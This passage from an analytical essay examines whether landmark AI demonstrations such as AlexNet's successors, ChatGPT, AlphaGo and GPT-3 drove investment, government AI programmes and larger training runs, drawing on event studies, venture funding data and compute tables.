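Ahmed and Wahed tried to connect the papers to computing power more directly. They found that firms' output at AI conferences rose by 29 papers for each standard deviation increase in the training compute of the year's best-known models. But their compute series has only 20 yearly values. Because the last value is so large that it dominates the rest, anything else that grew quickly in the late 2010s would have fitted about as well.

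### What the later ImageNet results add

Error rates measure capability more directly than paper counts do. The winning error fell from AlexNet's 16.4% in 2012 to 11.7% in 2013. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) gives 6.7% for Google's GoogLeNet in 2014 and 4.5% for Microsoft's ResNet in 2015, though the ResNet figure comes from a different set of test images and is only roughly comparable. The better of two people who had practised the task had an error rate of 5.1%. Between 2012 and 2015, the error fell by about 35% a year, compared with 8.5% between the first two contests.

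Adding teams tends to lower the winning error rate even if no team is better than before, since the winner is the best of a larger group. But if the teams' error rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three percentage points, going from 8 teams to 24 lowers the winner's expected error rate by only about 1.6 points, and going from 24 to 36 lowers it by another half a point. The winning error rate actually fell by 4.7 points in 2013 and 5.0 in 2014, so under this assumption most of the gain came from better networks.

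Companies' money may have paid for some of those better networks, as Google and Microsoft built the leading ones of 2014 and 2015. But other teams could also copy AlexNet's published design cheaply. To separate these, one would need a similar contest in which entrants knew about AlexNet but received no new money, and no such contest exists. (How much of the progress in vision came from compute and how much from better algorithms is a separate question, which growth accounting can partly answer.)

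Few errors remained by 2015, so there was little room to halve the error rate again. The slower progress after that year is therefore no evidence that investment had stopped improving results.

### Share prices after ChatGPT

An *event study* measures how far share prices moved around a given date, beyond what the whole market's movement would predict. Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) used one in *Generative AI and Firm Values* to find out which companies investors expected to benefit from ChatGPT.

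Researchers had a language model judge 19,265 job tasks by whether ChatGPT, or software built on similar models, could do them more efficiently. They then used employees' public profiles to work out how much of each company's work consisted of such tasks. Between 30 November and 14 December 2022, shares in the most exposed fifth of companies outperformed those in the least exposed fifth by 0.44% a day, or almost 5% in total. The two groups had not obviously diverged beforehand, and the gap did not reverse afterwards. The result also held within industries and when technology companies were excluded. *Generative AI and Firm Values*, a summary of the research by the asset manager Mirova, reports a sample of 2,518 companies and a daily gap of 0.35% after a fuller adjustment for the kinds of shares involved.

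In the first version of the study, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) followed prices for longer and found that the gap had passed 9% by 31 March 2023. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 before that date, so the later figure reflects reactions to two demonstrations. They concluded that investors took weeks to absorb the news.

The sample covers 2,518 companies but only one ChatGPT release, so anything else that favoured office-heavy companies in that fortnight would produce the same gap. On the day of the release, Jerome Powell, chair of the US Federal Reserve, signalled smaller rises in interest rates, and share prices jumped. The adjustments remove much of this effect but perhaps not all of it.

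Dessaint (2025), in *Discussion of “Generative AI and Firm Values”*, suggested comparing companies with those in a country where ChatGPT was unavailable. He also warned that a measure based on time saved may select jobs that AI can replace, which would build into the measure the study's conclusion that investors expected companies to save on labour. Whelan (2025), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, another commentary on the study, asked whether the shock was permanent and whether investors had raised their profit forecasts or only changed their discount rates. He also recommended studying more events.

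Two later studies cover more events. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) uses data from January 2024 to April 2026 to measure how closely each company's share price followed the growth of paid AI use on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of models. In the five days around the release of a new frontier model, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 1.7%, or 0.9% after adjustment, although the adjusted figure is only weakly significant. Releases of other models had smaller effects.

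The same gap averaged 0.60% a week over the whole period and was still 0.34% when Borri and colleagues left out the weeks with frontier releases. Investors were therefore either also revising their views between demonstrations or wanted extra return for holding risky AI-related shares. A study of release dates alone would detect neither. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, much of it from programmers, so the exposure measure may not suit every kind of company.

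Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 release dates at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from ChatGPT's launch to December 2025. They looked mainly at US government bonds, whose prices should respond if investors expect AI to change the whole economy. They compared changes in yields (the interest rates that bonds pay at their current prices) around the releases with changes around 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. Long-term yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities. The result is statistically significant for windows of 15 trading days either side of a release (p = 0.039 after allowing for the many bonds tested) but not for windows of 30 days (p = 0.132).

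The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In simple economic theory, yields should instead rise, because people who expect to be much richer save less. Andrews and Farboodi mention several possible explanations for a fall, including slower expected growth in consumption, extra saving by the wealthy and a safer-looking government budget, but they can't tell from their data which is right. Releases also came so often that every trading day of 2025 lies within 30 trading days of at least one, leaving no undisturbed days for comparison.

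They found that neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price moved much differently around the releases than around random dates. But Nvidia's value more than doubled in early 2023, as Eisfeldt and colleagues note, so investors clearly changed their minds about AI chips. They may have done so mainly in response to sales and customers' spending plans, which are announced on other days.

All these studies measure expectations. A share price reflects the profits investors expect a company to make, and it can rise on the day of a release even if nobody has bought a chip or trained a model. The 5% gap can't measure ChatGPT's own capability jump, which was small. A higher share price also raises money for a company only if it sells new shares. The companies in the study that gained most were mainly prospective users of AI, and an insurer that expects to save on office work has no reason to pay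 for a larger training run.

### Money for start-ups

Venture capital, the money that investors actually put into young companies, rose more slowly than the excitement. According to Tech Brew's *AI startups had a blockbuster year in 2024* (2025), AI start-ups raised $83 billion in 2021, $55.6 billion in 2023 and $101 billion in 2024. Someone looking only at these totals would conclude that ChatGPT had no effect for a year.

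Venture funding as a whole had fallen sharply as interest rates rose. In the third quarter of 2023, AI companies raised $17.9 billion, 27% more than a year earlier, while funding for all start-ups fell by 31% to $73 billion (Fortune, 2023). Funding for start-ups outside AI therefore fell by about 40%. If AI funding had fallen by the same proportion, AI companies would have raised about $8.5 billion that quarter, about $9 billion less than they did. In the United States, AI's share of venture funding more than doubled in 2023, according to Tech Brew's *AI is gobbling up a bigger slice* (2023).

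That $9 billion is probably too high an estimate of ChatGPT's effect. The same funds invest in both kinds of company, so a dollar that moves from a payments start-up to an AI start-up widens the gap by two dollars. Start-ups also had a good reason to begin describing themselves as AI companies. The 2024 figures suggest a lot of switching, since AI funding rose by about $45 billion while total venture funding rose by only $10 billion, so funding for other start-ups fell by about $35 billion. Money taken from other industries is as useful to AI developers as new money, but AI funding can't keep growing at that rate for long by drawing on a limited pool.

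*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) avoids the labelling problem. It covers 94,789 American start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021 and measures each one's exposure to generative AI by the jobs its employees held just before ChatGPT's release. After the release, the more exposed start-ups were more likely to receive venture capital, by a margin equal to 21% of the earlier average.

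They also compared venture firms by how much they had previously invested in exposed industries and states. Firms with more exposure made 7% more investments, but their average initial investment was 12% smaller. Together these changes imply that they invested about 6% less in total, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As in the share-price study, exposed companies are those whose staff could use AI, and very few of them train large models. Cheaper software work let such companies manage with smaller teams and less money. ChatGPT may have reduced what a typical new company needed to raise while the few companies that build frontier models were raising far more.

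## AlphaGo and the government programmes that followed

AlphaGo finished its match against Lee Sedol in Seoul on 15 March 2016. Two days later the South Korean government announced a trillion-won AI programme, an unusually direct response to a demonstration. AlphaGo's development is also unusually well documented, because DeepMind, rival programmers and Go associations recorded how strong Go programs were, what hardware they ran on and who built them. These records suggest that most of AlphaGo's jump in strength came from people and computers that Google had committed before the public had heard of the program. Capabilities that the governments' money later produced are much harder to find.

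### Go programs before AlphaGo

In Go, a weaker player can start with a *handicap* of extra stones on the board, so the handicap a program needs to beat a professional is a rough measure of its strength. According to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*, very strong players in 1998 could still beat programs after giving them 25 to 30 stones. Faster computers didn't help much until 2006, when programmers adopted *Monte Carlo tree search*, in which a program plays out many partly random games from the current position and favours the moves that win most often. In 2008 the program MoGo beat a high-ranking professional with a nine-stone handicap. Programs needed seven stones in 2010, four in March 2012 and three in June 2013.

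That is about 1.2 stones a year. At that pace programs would have needed no handicap by the end of 2015, but they stalled. In October 2015 Zen, one of the two best programs on sale, lost an even match 3–1 to a German amateur ranked 6 dan. (Amateur ranks go up to about 7 dan, and professionals have their own scale up to 9 dan.) computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* treats a top professional as equal to a 9-dan amateur and each amateur grade as one stone. On that scale Zen was still about three stones weaker than a top professional, as it had been in 2013. These comparisons are rough, because the programs ran on anything from laptops to supercomputers and the British Go Association says it isn't clear how seriously the professionals took these exhibition games.

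Neural networks were already advancing computer Go before AlphaGo appeared. In December 2014, *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) described a network that predicted an expert's next move 44% of the time. The same month, *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reported 55%. The second network chose its moves without any search, yet it played as well as a tree-search program that simulated two million positions per move.

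Two of Maddison's co-authors, Aja Huang and David Silver, worked at DeepMind and later built AlphaGo. A third, Ilya Sutskever of Google Brain, was one of AlexNet's three authors and had joined Google when it bought Hinton's company. So AlphaGo was partly a product of the investment that followed AlexNet.

Facebook had a rival project. Tian and Zhu (2015), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, trained a network for around two weeks on four graphics processors in a single machine. It predicted 57% of expert moves. Their first version, released on a public Go server in August 2015, played at about the lowest dan rank. A later version that combined the network with tree search held a steady 5 dan rank and came third in a computer tournament in January 2016.

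### What DeepMind put in

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) explains how their team then built the program. They trained a "policy network" on 30 million moves from human games until it predicted 57% of them. Versions of this network then played thousands of games against one another, and the team adjusted them to favour moves that led to wins. The team used these games to train a second network, the "value network", to estimate who would win from a given position. During a game, AlphaGo used the policy network to choose which moves to explore and the value network to avoid playing every line to the end.

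Silver and Hassabis give 44% as the previous record for predicting moves. They omit the 55% result that Silver and Huang had helped publish 13 months earlier, so the final improvement looks larger than it was.

In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage tried to work out how much of the jump came from new ideas. He put the team at 15 to 20 people, larger than that of any earlier Go program he knew of. He also pointed to the hardware tests DeepMind had published in *Nature* that January, which gave each configuration two seconds per move and measured its strength as an *Elo rating*. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their games, which is 76% for a 200-point lead and 91% for a 400-point lead.

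| Ordinary processors (CPUs) | Graphics processors (GPUs) | Elo rating | Expected wins against the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 | – |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 | 96% |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 | 71% |
| 428 | 64 | 2,937 | 57% |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | 76% |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 | 54% |

The program was the same throughout, so hardware alone added almost 1,000 points, taking AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. The second-largest configuration beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015, although Fan won two of five faster informal games. DeepMind kept the result secret until 27 January 2016. The version that beat Lee in March was about 600 points stronger, more than AlphaGo had gained by going from two graphics processors to 280. It ran on new chips Google had designed, but Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* credits the improvement to months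 of further self-play.

### Brundage's adjustment

Brundage argues that one must adjust for hardware, data and effort before calling a result a break in progress. He had proposed something similar in *Modeling progress in AI* (2015). In his view a field has several states of the art at once, such as the best performance on a small computer by a small team and the best on a huge cluster by a dozen or more leading researchers. Comparing AlphaGo on its cluster with a program like Crazy Stone mixes the two. He concluded that AlphaGo was impressive but slightly less significant than it seemed.

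Brundage's hardware adjustment is weaker than it looks. He notes that with one graphics processor, AlphaGo would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest version of Zen. But the table shows that a second graphics processor added 557 rating points, more than the next 278 combined. Perhaps a single processor could not evaluate positions fast enough to keep up with the search. Facebook's program used up to 64 graphics processors, according to Brundage, and Tian and Zhu considered it about level with Zen and Crazy Stone. On these figures, AlphaGo with only two should have beaten any of the three programs in more than nine games out of ten. Scientific American also reports that spreading AlphaGo over many machines improved it only marginally.

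Hardware explains more of AlphaGo's lead over the older programs. In a 2015 tournament, most of these ran on 6 to 20 ordinary processor cores (*Hundred and eleventh KGS Computer Go Tournament*, 2015). All these figures are for playing. Training AlphaGo also took what Silver and Hassabis call "a huge amount of compute power", which a two-person team would have struggled to get.

Data probably made little difference. AlphaGo learned from about 160,000 human games, while Tian and Zhu had a public set of about 170,000, and their program predicted moves just as accurately. DeepMind later trained AlphaGo Zero without any human games.

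The remaining explanation is effort. Brundage argues that progress is to be expected when many of the best people in an area work on a problem together, and that Silver and Huang already knew a great deal about computer Go. This is plausible but harder to test than the effect of hardware, because DeepMind could run AlphaGo on fewer chips but nobody can rerun the project with two researchers. The closest comparison is Facebook's program, which had two authors, similar data and an equally accurate network, and reached strong amateur level at about the time AlphaGo beat a professional. AlphaGo differed mainly in its self-play, value network and extensive engineering, which a larger team would be expected to add. Scientific American also found no "genuinely novel insights or breakthroughs" in the algorithms, only known techniques and superb engineering. Still, a comparison of two teams can't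 separate the effect of the number of researchers from that of their ability.

This kind of adjustment explains a jump but doesn't make it smaller. A champion-level Go program still arrived in 2016, and anyone predicting the date had to guess that Google would put a large team on the problem. Brundage reports that game-AI experts who met about a year earlier generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go. They had noticed an overhang, in the sense used earlier. Brundage adds that if the same project had started 10 or 20 years later, better hardware might have taken it from amateur to superhuman level in one leap.

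### Did a decade of progress come at once?

Many people instead saw AlphaGo as a decade of progress in one step. Silver and Hassabis wrote that experts had expected a program to need at least another ten years to beat an elite professional, and Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, had said much the same.

Forecasters who used data disagreed widely. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in program strength and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. The best programs had then only just reached 4 dan on the main Go server, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Shotwell Updates Computer Coverage, Challenges Kissinger* (2011). But an extrapolation by Bob Hearn of Dartmouth College gave 32 years until a program beat any professional. In *How long until a computer beats a pro*, Hearn found this surprisingly long and noted that it assumed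 no improvement in the search method. Yamashita's success is therefore weaker evidence for extrapolating trends than it seems. The trend stalled after 2013, and his forecast came close only because neural networks and a large team arrived in time.

The handicap record gives a rough estimate of how many years of progress AlphaGo represented, the same measure used for AlexNet. In October 2015 the commercial programs were about three stones behind the top professionals. At the old pace of 1.2 stones a year, they would have caught up in spring 2018, so AlphaGo came about two years early. Including the flat period after 2013 lowers the old pace to about 0.85 stones a year, which means AlphaGo came about three years early.

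Games between programs produce a larger estimate. AlphaGo on a single machine beat its rivals even after giving them a handicap of four stones (free moves), and DeepMind later estimated that the version that played Lee could give the October version three stones. Together these figures put AlphaGo about six and a half stones ahead of the commercial programs, or five to seven years of progress. This is probably too high, because a program trained against itself may be especially good at beating other programs, and because the comparison left out the newest neural-network rivals. Brundage notes that Facebook's program had gained two or three grades within a few months. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016.

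All of these estimates are under ten years, and Brundage's own guess, "a few years ahead of schedule", fits the evidence better than a decade does. Someone who took the stall of 2013–2015 as the normal pace could reasonably have expected to wait ten years, but that pace had already ended when the first strong neural networks appeared.

### South Korea's trillion won

President Park Geun-hye met officials and AI experts on 17 March 2016. *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D* (Yonhap, 2016) describes a "hastily-arranged meeting" at which Park called AlphaGo a wake-up call about the importance of new technologies. The government said it would spend 1 trillion won, then about $840 million, on the AI industry by 2020 and support a research centre that Samsung, LG, Hyundai Motor, Naver, SK Telecom and KT had agreed to join. Park separately promised a council of about 20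 officials and civilian experts to overhaul the country's research spending.

Futurism's *Boosting AI in South Korea* says that each of the six companies planned to invest about 3 billion won, so together they would add 18 billion, less than 2% of the government's 1 trillion won. The government's money came to about $170 million a year, roughly five times the cost of training AlphaGo Zero as estimated by a source Ahmed and Wahed cite.

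Few demonstrations have had such a clear effect on what officials said. *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem* (McFaul, Chahal and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Park later credited the "AlphaGo shock" with teaching the country "the importance of AI before it is too late". It is less clear how much of the money was new. A government can hardly design a five-year programme and sign up six of the country's largest companies in two days. Officials had known about the match since January, and some of the work may be older than that. ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent*, published on the last day of the match, complained that South Korea was behind in AI but mentioned that the government and some businesses were already doing research. A reasonable guess is that AlphaGo set the date of the announcement and raised its size, while at least part of the content already existed.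 Working out how much was added would require the ministry's budget plans from before the match.

Actual spending may also have differed from the announced sum. Park lost office in March 2017, with most of the programme's term still to run. In May 2018 her successor's science ministry announced 2.2 trillion won for AI research and infrastructure by 2022, partly to catch up with neighbouring countries, according to OpenGov Asia. The two periods overlap, so one can't simply add the sums.

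### China's 2017 plan

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan called AI a new focus of international competition and aimed for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The figures usually quoted from it, 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion (about $150 billion) by 2030, are targets for the size of the core AI industry. The plan gives no overall budget for government spending.

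In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee described AlphaGo as China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into starting its space programme. He was referring to the May 2017 match in which a newer version beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. The match ended only six weeks before the date on the plan, too short a time for ministries to have drafted a national strategy from nothing.

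Lee Sedol's defeat, 16 months before the 2017 plan, is more likely to have influenced it. Academics who had advised the Chinese government told the *New York Times* in 2017 that the defeat had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. But China was already moving towards an AI policy. The State Council had listed AI among the priorities of its "Internet Plus" programme in July 2015, eight months before Lee's match, and in May 2016 several ministries issued a three-year plan for AI under that programme. AlphaGo may well have made the 2017 plan more ambitious or brought it forward, but China would probably have produced a plan without it.

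### What the programmes produced

McFaul and colleagues, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, assessed South Korea seven years after the match. The country ranked third in the world for AI patents filed between 2010 and 2021 and eleventh for research papers, behind Japan and Italy. Both counts pool the years before and after 2016, so they can't show whether anything changed after 2016. Investment in private South Korean AI companies reached $2.76 billion in 2021, several times the yearly value of the 2016 programme, but it had been rising almost every year since 2014. McFaul and colleagues did not trace any system or result to the trillion won, and they called the effect of the government's later data and cloud-computing schemes uncertain.

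Chinese companies were already investing heavily in AI before AlphaGo, so the strength of Chinese laboratories today is not clear evidence that the Chinese plan worked. The search company Baidu had hired Andrew Ng, one of the best-known researchers in deep learning, to lead its AI work, as Brundage mentioned in a December 2015 post. DeepSeek, whose models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, grew out of a hedge fund that bought its own chips. The plan may still have helped by encouraging universities to open AI courses and local governments to support AI companies, but the benefits of training more people would be spread over many years and many employers. Measuring them would require a similar country without such a plan, and there is no obvious candidate.

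Brundage wrote in the same post that companies had also put many billions of dollars into AI and robotics over the previous few years, and that Toyota and the newly founded OpenAI had just announced billion-dollar research centres. A rise in AI spending after March 2016 is therefore not, on its own, evidence that AlphaGo caused it.

The later capability gain easiest to connect with AlphaGo is in Go itself. The program Zen had lost to an amateur in October 2015. According to Uberdude in *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*, it later beat a 6-dan professional with a two-stone handicap, a first for a commercial program. Computer-go.info's list of matches shows that by July 2017 Zen and another program, CGI, had each beaten a 9-dan professional 2–0 with no handicap. The developers of both programs could read DeepMind's method in *Nature*, and the Japanese internet company Dwango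 backed Zen's developers.

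## GPT-3 and the surge that came late

South Korea's government announced a trillion-won programme two days after AlphaGo's match ended. GPT-3 had a much slower effect on the companies best placed to outdo it. Google took almost two years to publish a language model trained with eight times as much compute as GPT-3, and nobody published one with ten times as much until OpenAI did in March 2023.

### What OpenAI had shown

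GPT-3 had nearly the same design as OpenAI's previous language model, GPT-2, but was 117 times larger. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next piece of text, using material mostly from the internet. Yet it could also attempt arithmetic, translation and anagrams when given a few examples.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), was just as struck by how predictable the improvement had been. OpenAI's researchers had already found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its size, data and training compute grow. Gwern had expected the gains to be fading by GPT-3's size, but GPT-3 landed on the curve. This supported the *scaling hypothesis*, the idea that simple networks can become generally intelligent mainly by training very large ones on a lot of varied data.

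Most researchers weren't impressed by GPT-3 at first. Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper" summed up the consensus, because scores on standard tests had risen only moderately. Opinion shifted over the next six months, after OpenAI gave outsiders limited access and they began posting what the model wrote.

GPT-3 was expensive by the standards of AI research. Early estimates put the computing cost of its training run at about $5 million. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier for Rethink Priorities, puts it at $12 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $33 million. Cottier's estimate rises to $49 million when failed attempts and preliminary experiments are included.

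### Jones's forecast

In July 2020, Andy Jones predicted in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, on "timelines measured in months". He thought the overhang was large enough to allow it.

Jones's argument was mostly arithmetic. GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in compute and perhaps another $10 million in labour. A hundred times as much compute would cost $500 million at the same prices, and Jones allowed $1 billion or more for the whole project. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital expenditure, a total of $120 billion, which Jones rounded to $100 billion. The project would therefore take about 1% of their yearly spending. Waymo, a self-driving-car company, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that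 Jones thought was much further from market.

Compute might also have been cheaper than GPT-3's cost suggested. Jones estimated that a $10,000 Nvidia V100 chip provided a petaflop-day (a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations a second) for about $1,000. In theory, a $1,000 gaming card could do the same work for $25. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop-days, so at $25 each, a project 100 times larger would have needed about $9 million of compute. Jones doubted that anyone could get close to the $25 price in practice.

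He also listed obstacles other than money. OpenAI's scaling research suggested that the curve might break down at around 10,000 petaflop-days, less than three times GPT-3's compute. A commenter replied that the breaking point was very uncertain and could be 100 times higher. Connecting hundreds of thousands of chips might require new methods that would take more than a few months to test. If many companies trained similar models, competition might drive profits towards zero.

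Chip supply was probably a tighter limit than Jones allowed. He estimated that GPT-3 had used about $5 million worth of V100s, or 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales. A project 100 times larger would therefore have needed a whole quarter's sales, so several companies could hardly have each started one within months. Google was an exception because it designed its own AI chips. A project ten times larger than GPT-3 would have needed a tenth of a quarter's sales and cost about $50 million in compute, or $120 million on Cottier's higher estimate. Any of the companies Jones named could have managed that.

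### How large the successors were

We can check the forecast against Epoch AI's database. The last column of the table shows how large the biggest model would have been if training compute had grown fourfold a year after GPT-3, roughly its pace over the previous decade.

| Model | Developer | Published | Training compute, FLOP | Multiple of GPT-3 | Multiple at fourfold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
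| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1×10²³ | 1 | 1 |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 3.7×10²³ | 1.2 | 5.3 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 8.6×10²³ | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 8 December 2021 | 6.3×10²³ | 2.0 | 8.3 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory | 23 December 2021 | 1.0×10²⁴ | 3.2 | 8.8 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5×10²⁴ | 8.1 | 13 |
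| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1×10²⁵ | 68 | 48 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0×10²⁵ | 161 | 132 |

No published model passed GPT-3's training compute for 14 months, and the first to do so came from a start-up, AI21 Labs. The tenfold mark fell after 33 months, with GPT-4, and the hundredfold mark after 42 months, with Gemini Ultra. (The table leaves out Google's FLAN, which the database puts at 6.5 times GPT-3 in September 2021. That figure is hard to square with the 1.2 times it gives for LaMDA, a Google model of the same size.)

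The two largest figures are rough. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute from the chips and time used, and Gemini Ultra's partly from its test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If Gemini Ultra used half as much compute as estimated, it fell short of 100 times GPT-3's. In that case, the first model reliably estimated to have passed that mark was Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024, at 123 times, though Jones was wrong by years either way.

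Counting a model's weights instead of its training compute makes the forecast look better than it was. In January 2021 Google published Switch, which had many times more weights than GPT-3 but used only a few of them for each piece of text. Google trained it with about a quarter of GPT-3's compute.

It is harder to tell whether GPT-3 sped up growth at all. Measured from GPT-3, the largest models fell behind the fourfold pace for two years and then overtook it. But GPT-3 was itself unusually large, and Cottier estimates that it came about 11 months (range 5 to 17) earlier than people in the field would have expected. Starting the fourfold line 11 months later divides every figure in the last column by about 3.6, which puts PaLM ahead of the trend instead of behind it.

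In spring 2021, nine months after his post, Jones commented that it was "pretty 'shrill'" and that reality had "substantially undershot" his fears. He still saw a substantial chance of a model ten times larger than GPT-3 within 18 months, the longest period he thought "months" could cover. That didn't happen within 18 months of either the post or the comment. The largest published models were about three times the size of GPT-3 at the end of 2021 (6.5 times, counting FLAN) and nearly nine times in October 2022.

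Jones thought his mistake was treating his own reaction to GPT-3 as typical. He had dropped everything to work on AI safety and knew of nobody else who had. He still believed that companies could afford far larger projects, but persuading the people who controlled the budgets was "apparently much harder than I thought".

### Who copied GPT-3

Many developers responded to GPT-3 by building models of about the same size. According to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), the number of models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP rose from five by 2020 to 32 by 2022. So the money and talent that GPT-3 attracted mostly went into catching up with it.

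Cottier studied nine such models in detail, including GPT-3. DeepMind was the first to produce a better model than GPT-3. It finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, but did not disclose the model for another year. Meta was the first to replicate GPT-3 successfully, and released the result, OPT-175B, in May 2022.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
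| Computing cost including experiments and failures | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta paid about a seventh as much for the final run, partly because Nvidia's newer A100 chips could be up to six times as efficient as the V100s that OpenAI had used. Published methods and free software also made the job easier.

Smaller groups struggled first to get enough chips and then to find people who knew how to train very large models. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 using donated computing, but the model it produced was trained on less than a third as much compute. Cottier estimates that a developer with $10 million for compute would have needed only about four people with two years' combined experience training large language models. A developer with $2 million would have had to waste almost nothing, which required staff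 and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. He was 85% confident that no university, very small company or government laboratory had publicly built such a model on its own.

DeepMind and Google had the chips, data and engineers, but Rethink Priorities concludes that they didn't realize how useful models like GPT-3 would be or how predictable the gains from scaling were. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped up copying, ahead of donated computing and free software.

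Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. At fourfold yearly growth, a six-month head start makes a company's largest model about twice as big at any given date, with a range of about 1.1 to 8 times. The effect is real but far smaller than Jones expected. It is also very uncertain, because Cottier could not isolate the effect of the paper's contents from that of earlier rumours or later excitement. A DeepMind researcher told him that colleagues had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 came out, but that GPT-3 added "an organizational push".

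### Why Google and DeepMind held back

Unlike Jones, Gwern predicted in 2020 that few organisations would change their approach, much less start an "arms race". When a commenter on Jones's post asked why Google hadn't already trained a much larger model, Gwern answered that its laboratories didn't believe in the scaling hypothesis. Gwern argued that Google Brain wanted results it could soon use in products, while DeepMind thought it would have to reproduce the brain's abilities module by module and had secure funding, so it saw no reason to hurry. OpenAI had less money and fewer people, so it could compete only by betting on an idea that its rivals rejected. Gwern thought these rivals could easily have bought the chips but lacked "the courage of their convictions".

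This was a better guide to the next two years than Jones's forecast, but it was too harsh on DeepMind, which trained Gopher within months. In 2022 Gwern acknowledged that both laboratories had "moved enormously towards scaling" and that DeepMind had done so quickly. But Gopher used only twice GPT-3's compute, so DeepMind had accepted that language models were worth building without yet committing heavily to scale.

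Google also had people who believed in scaling but couldn't get the chips. David Luan ran engineering at OpenAI and later led Google's work on large language models. In Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he describes an internal market where Google Brain researchers bought chip time with credits. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to stop working. Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, had been talking about models with a trillion weights since 2017. Luan thinks Google would have "destroyed" OpenAI if it had given Shazeer half its AI chips. Luan's account is favorable to OpenAI, but he had worked at both companies.

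Google's leaders have since said much the same. Sergey Brin, the company's co-founder, says in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025) that Google "underinvested" after publishing the transformer design in 2017 and didn't take it seriously enough. He says it was also afraid to offer a chatbot to the public because "chatbots say dumb things". Gwern's 2022 review had predicted that this fear would keep the largest companies from giving the public direct access to their models. Gwern later called this the review's most important wrong prediction, since ChatGPT's success soon frightened the companies into releasing their models.

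Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) that even Google didn't have enough compute for two frontier projects, and that the shock of ChatGPT led it to merge DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023. But the merger shows that Google's leaders could concentrate people and chips on one project once they wanted to. The compute shortage and the credit market explain why enthusiasts inside Google couldn't build a much larger model by themselves, but Gwern's and Cottier's explanation, a lack of conviction, best explains why nobody above them stepped in.

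### The price of waiting

When the much larger models came, they cost less than Jones had assumed. Dubach's *Do Not Disturb My Circles* cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra. By that estimate, Gemini Ultra cost about $1.2 million for as much compute as GPT-3 used, between a tenth and a quarter of what OpenAI had paid. So a company could have had a good reason to wait for cheaper chips. But Brin calls Google's delay a mistake, and Luan describes a company that couldn't organise itself.

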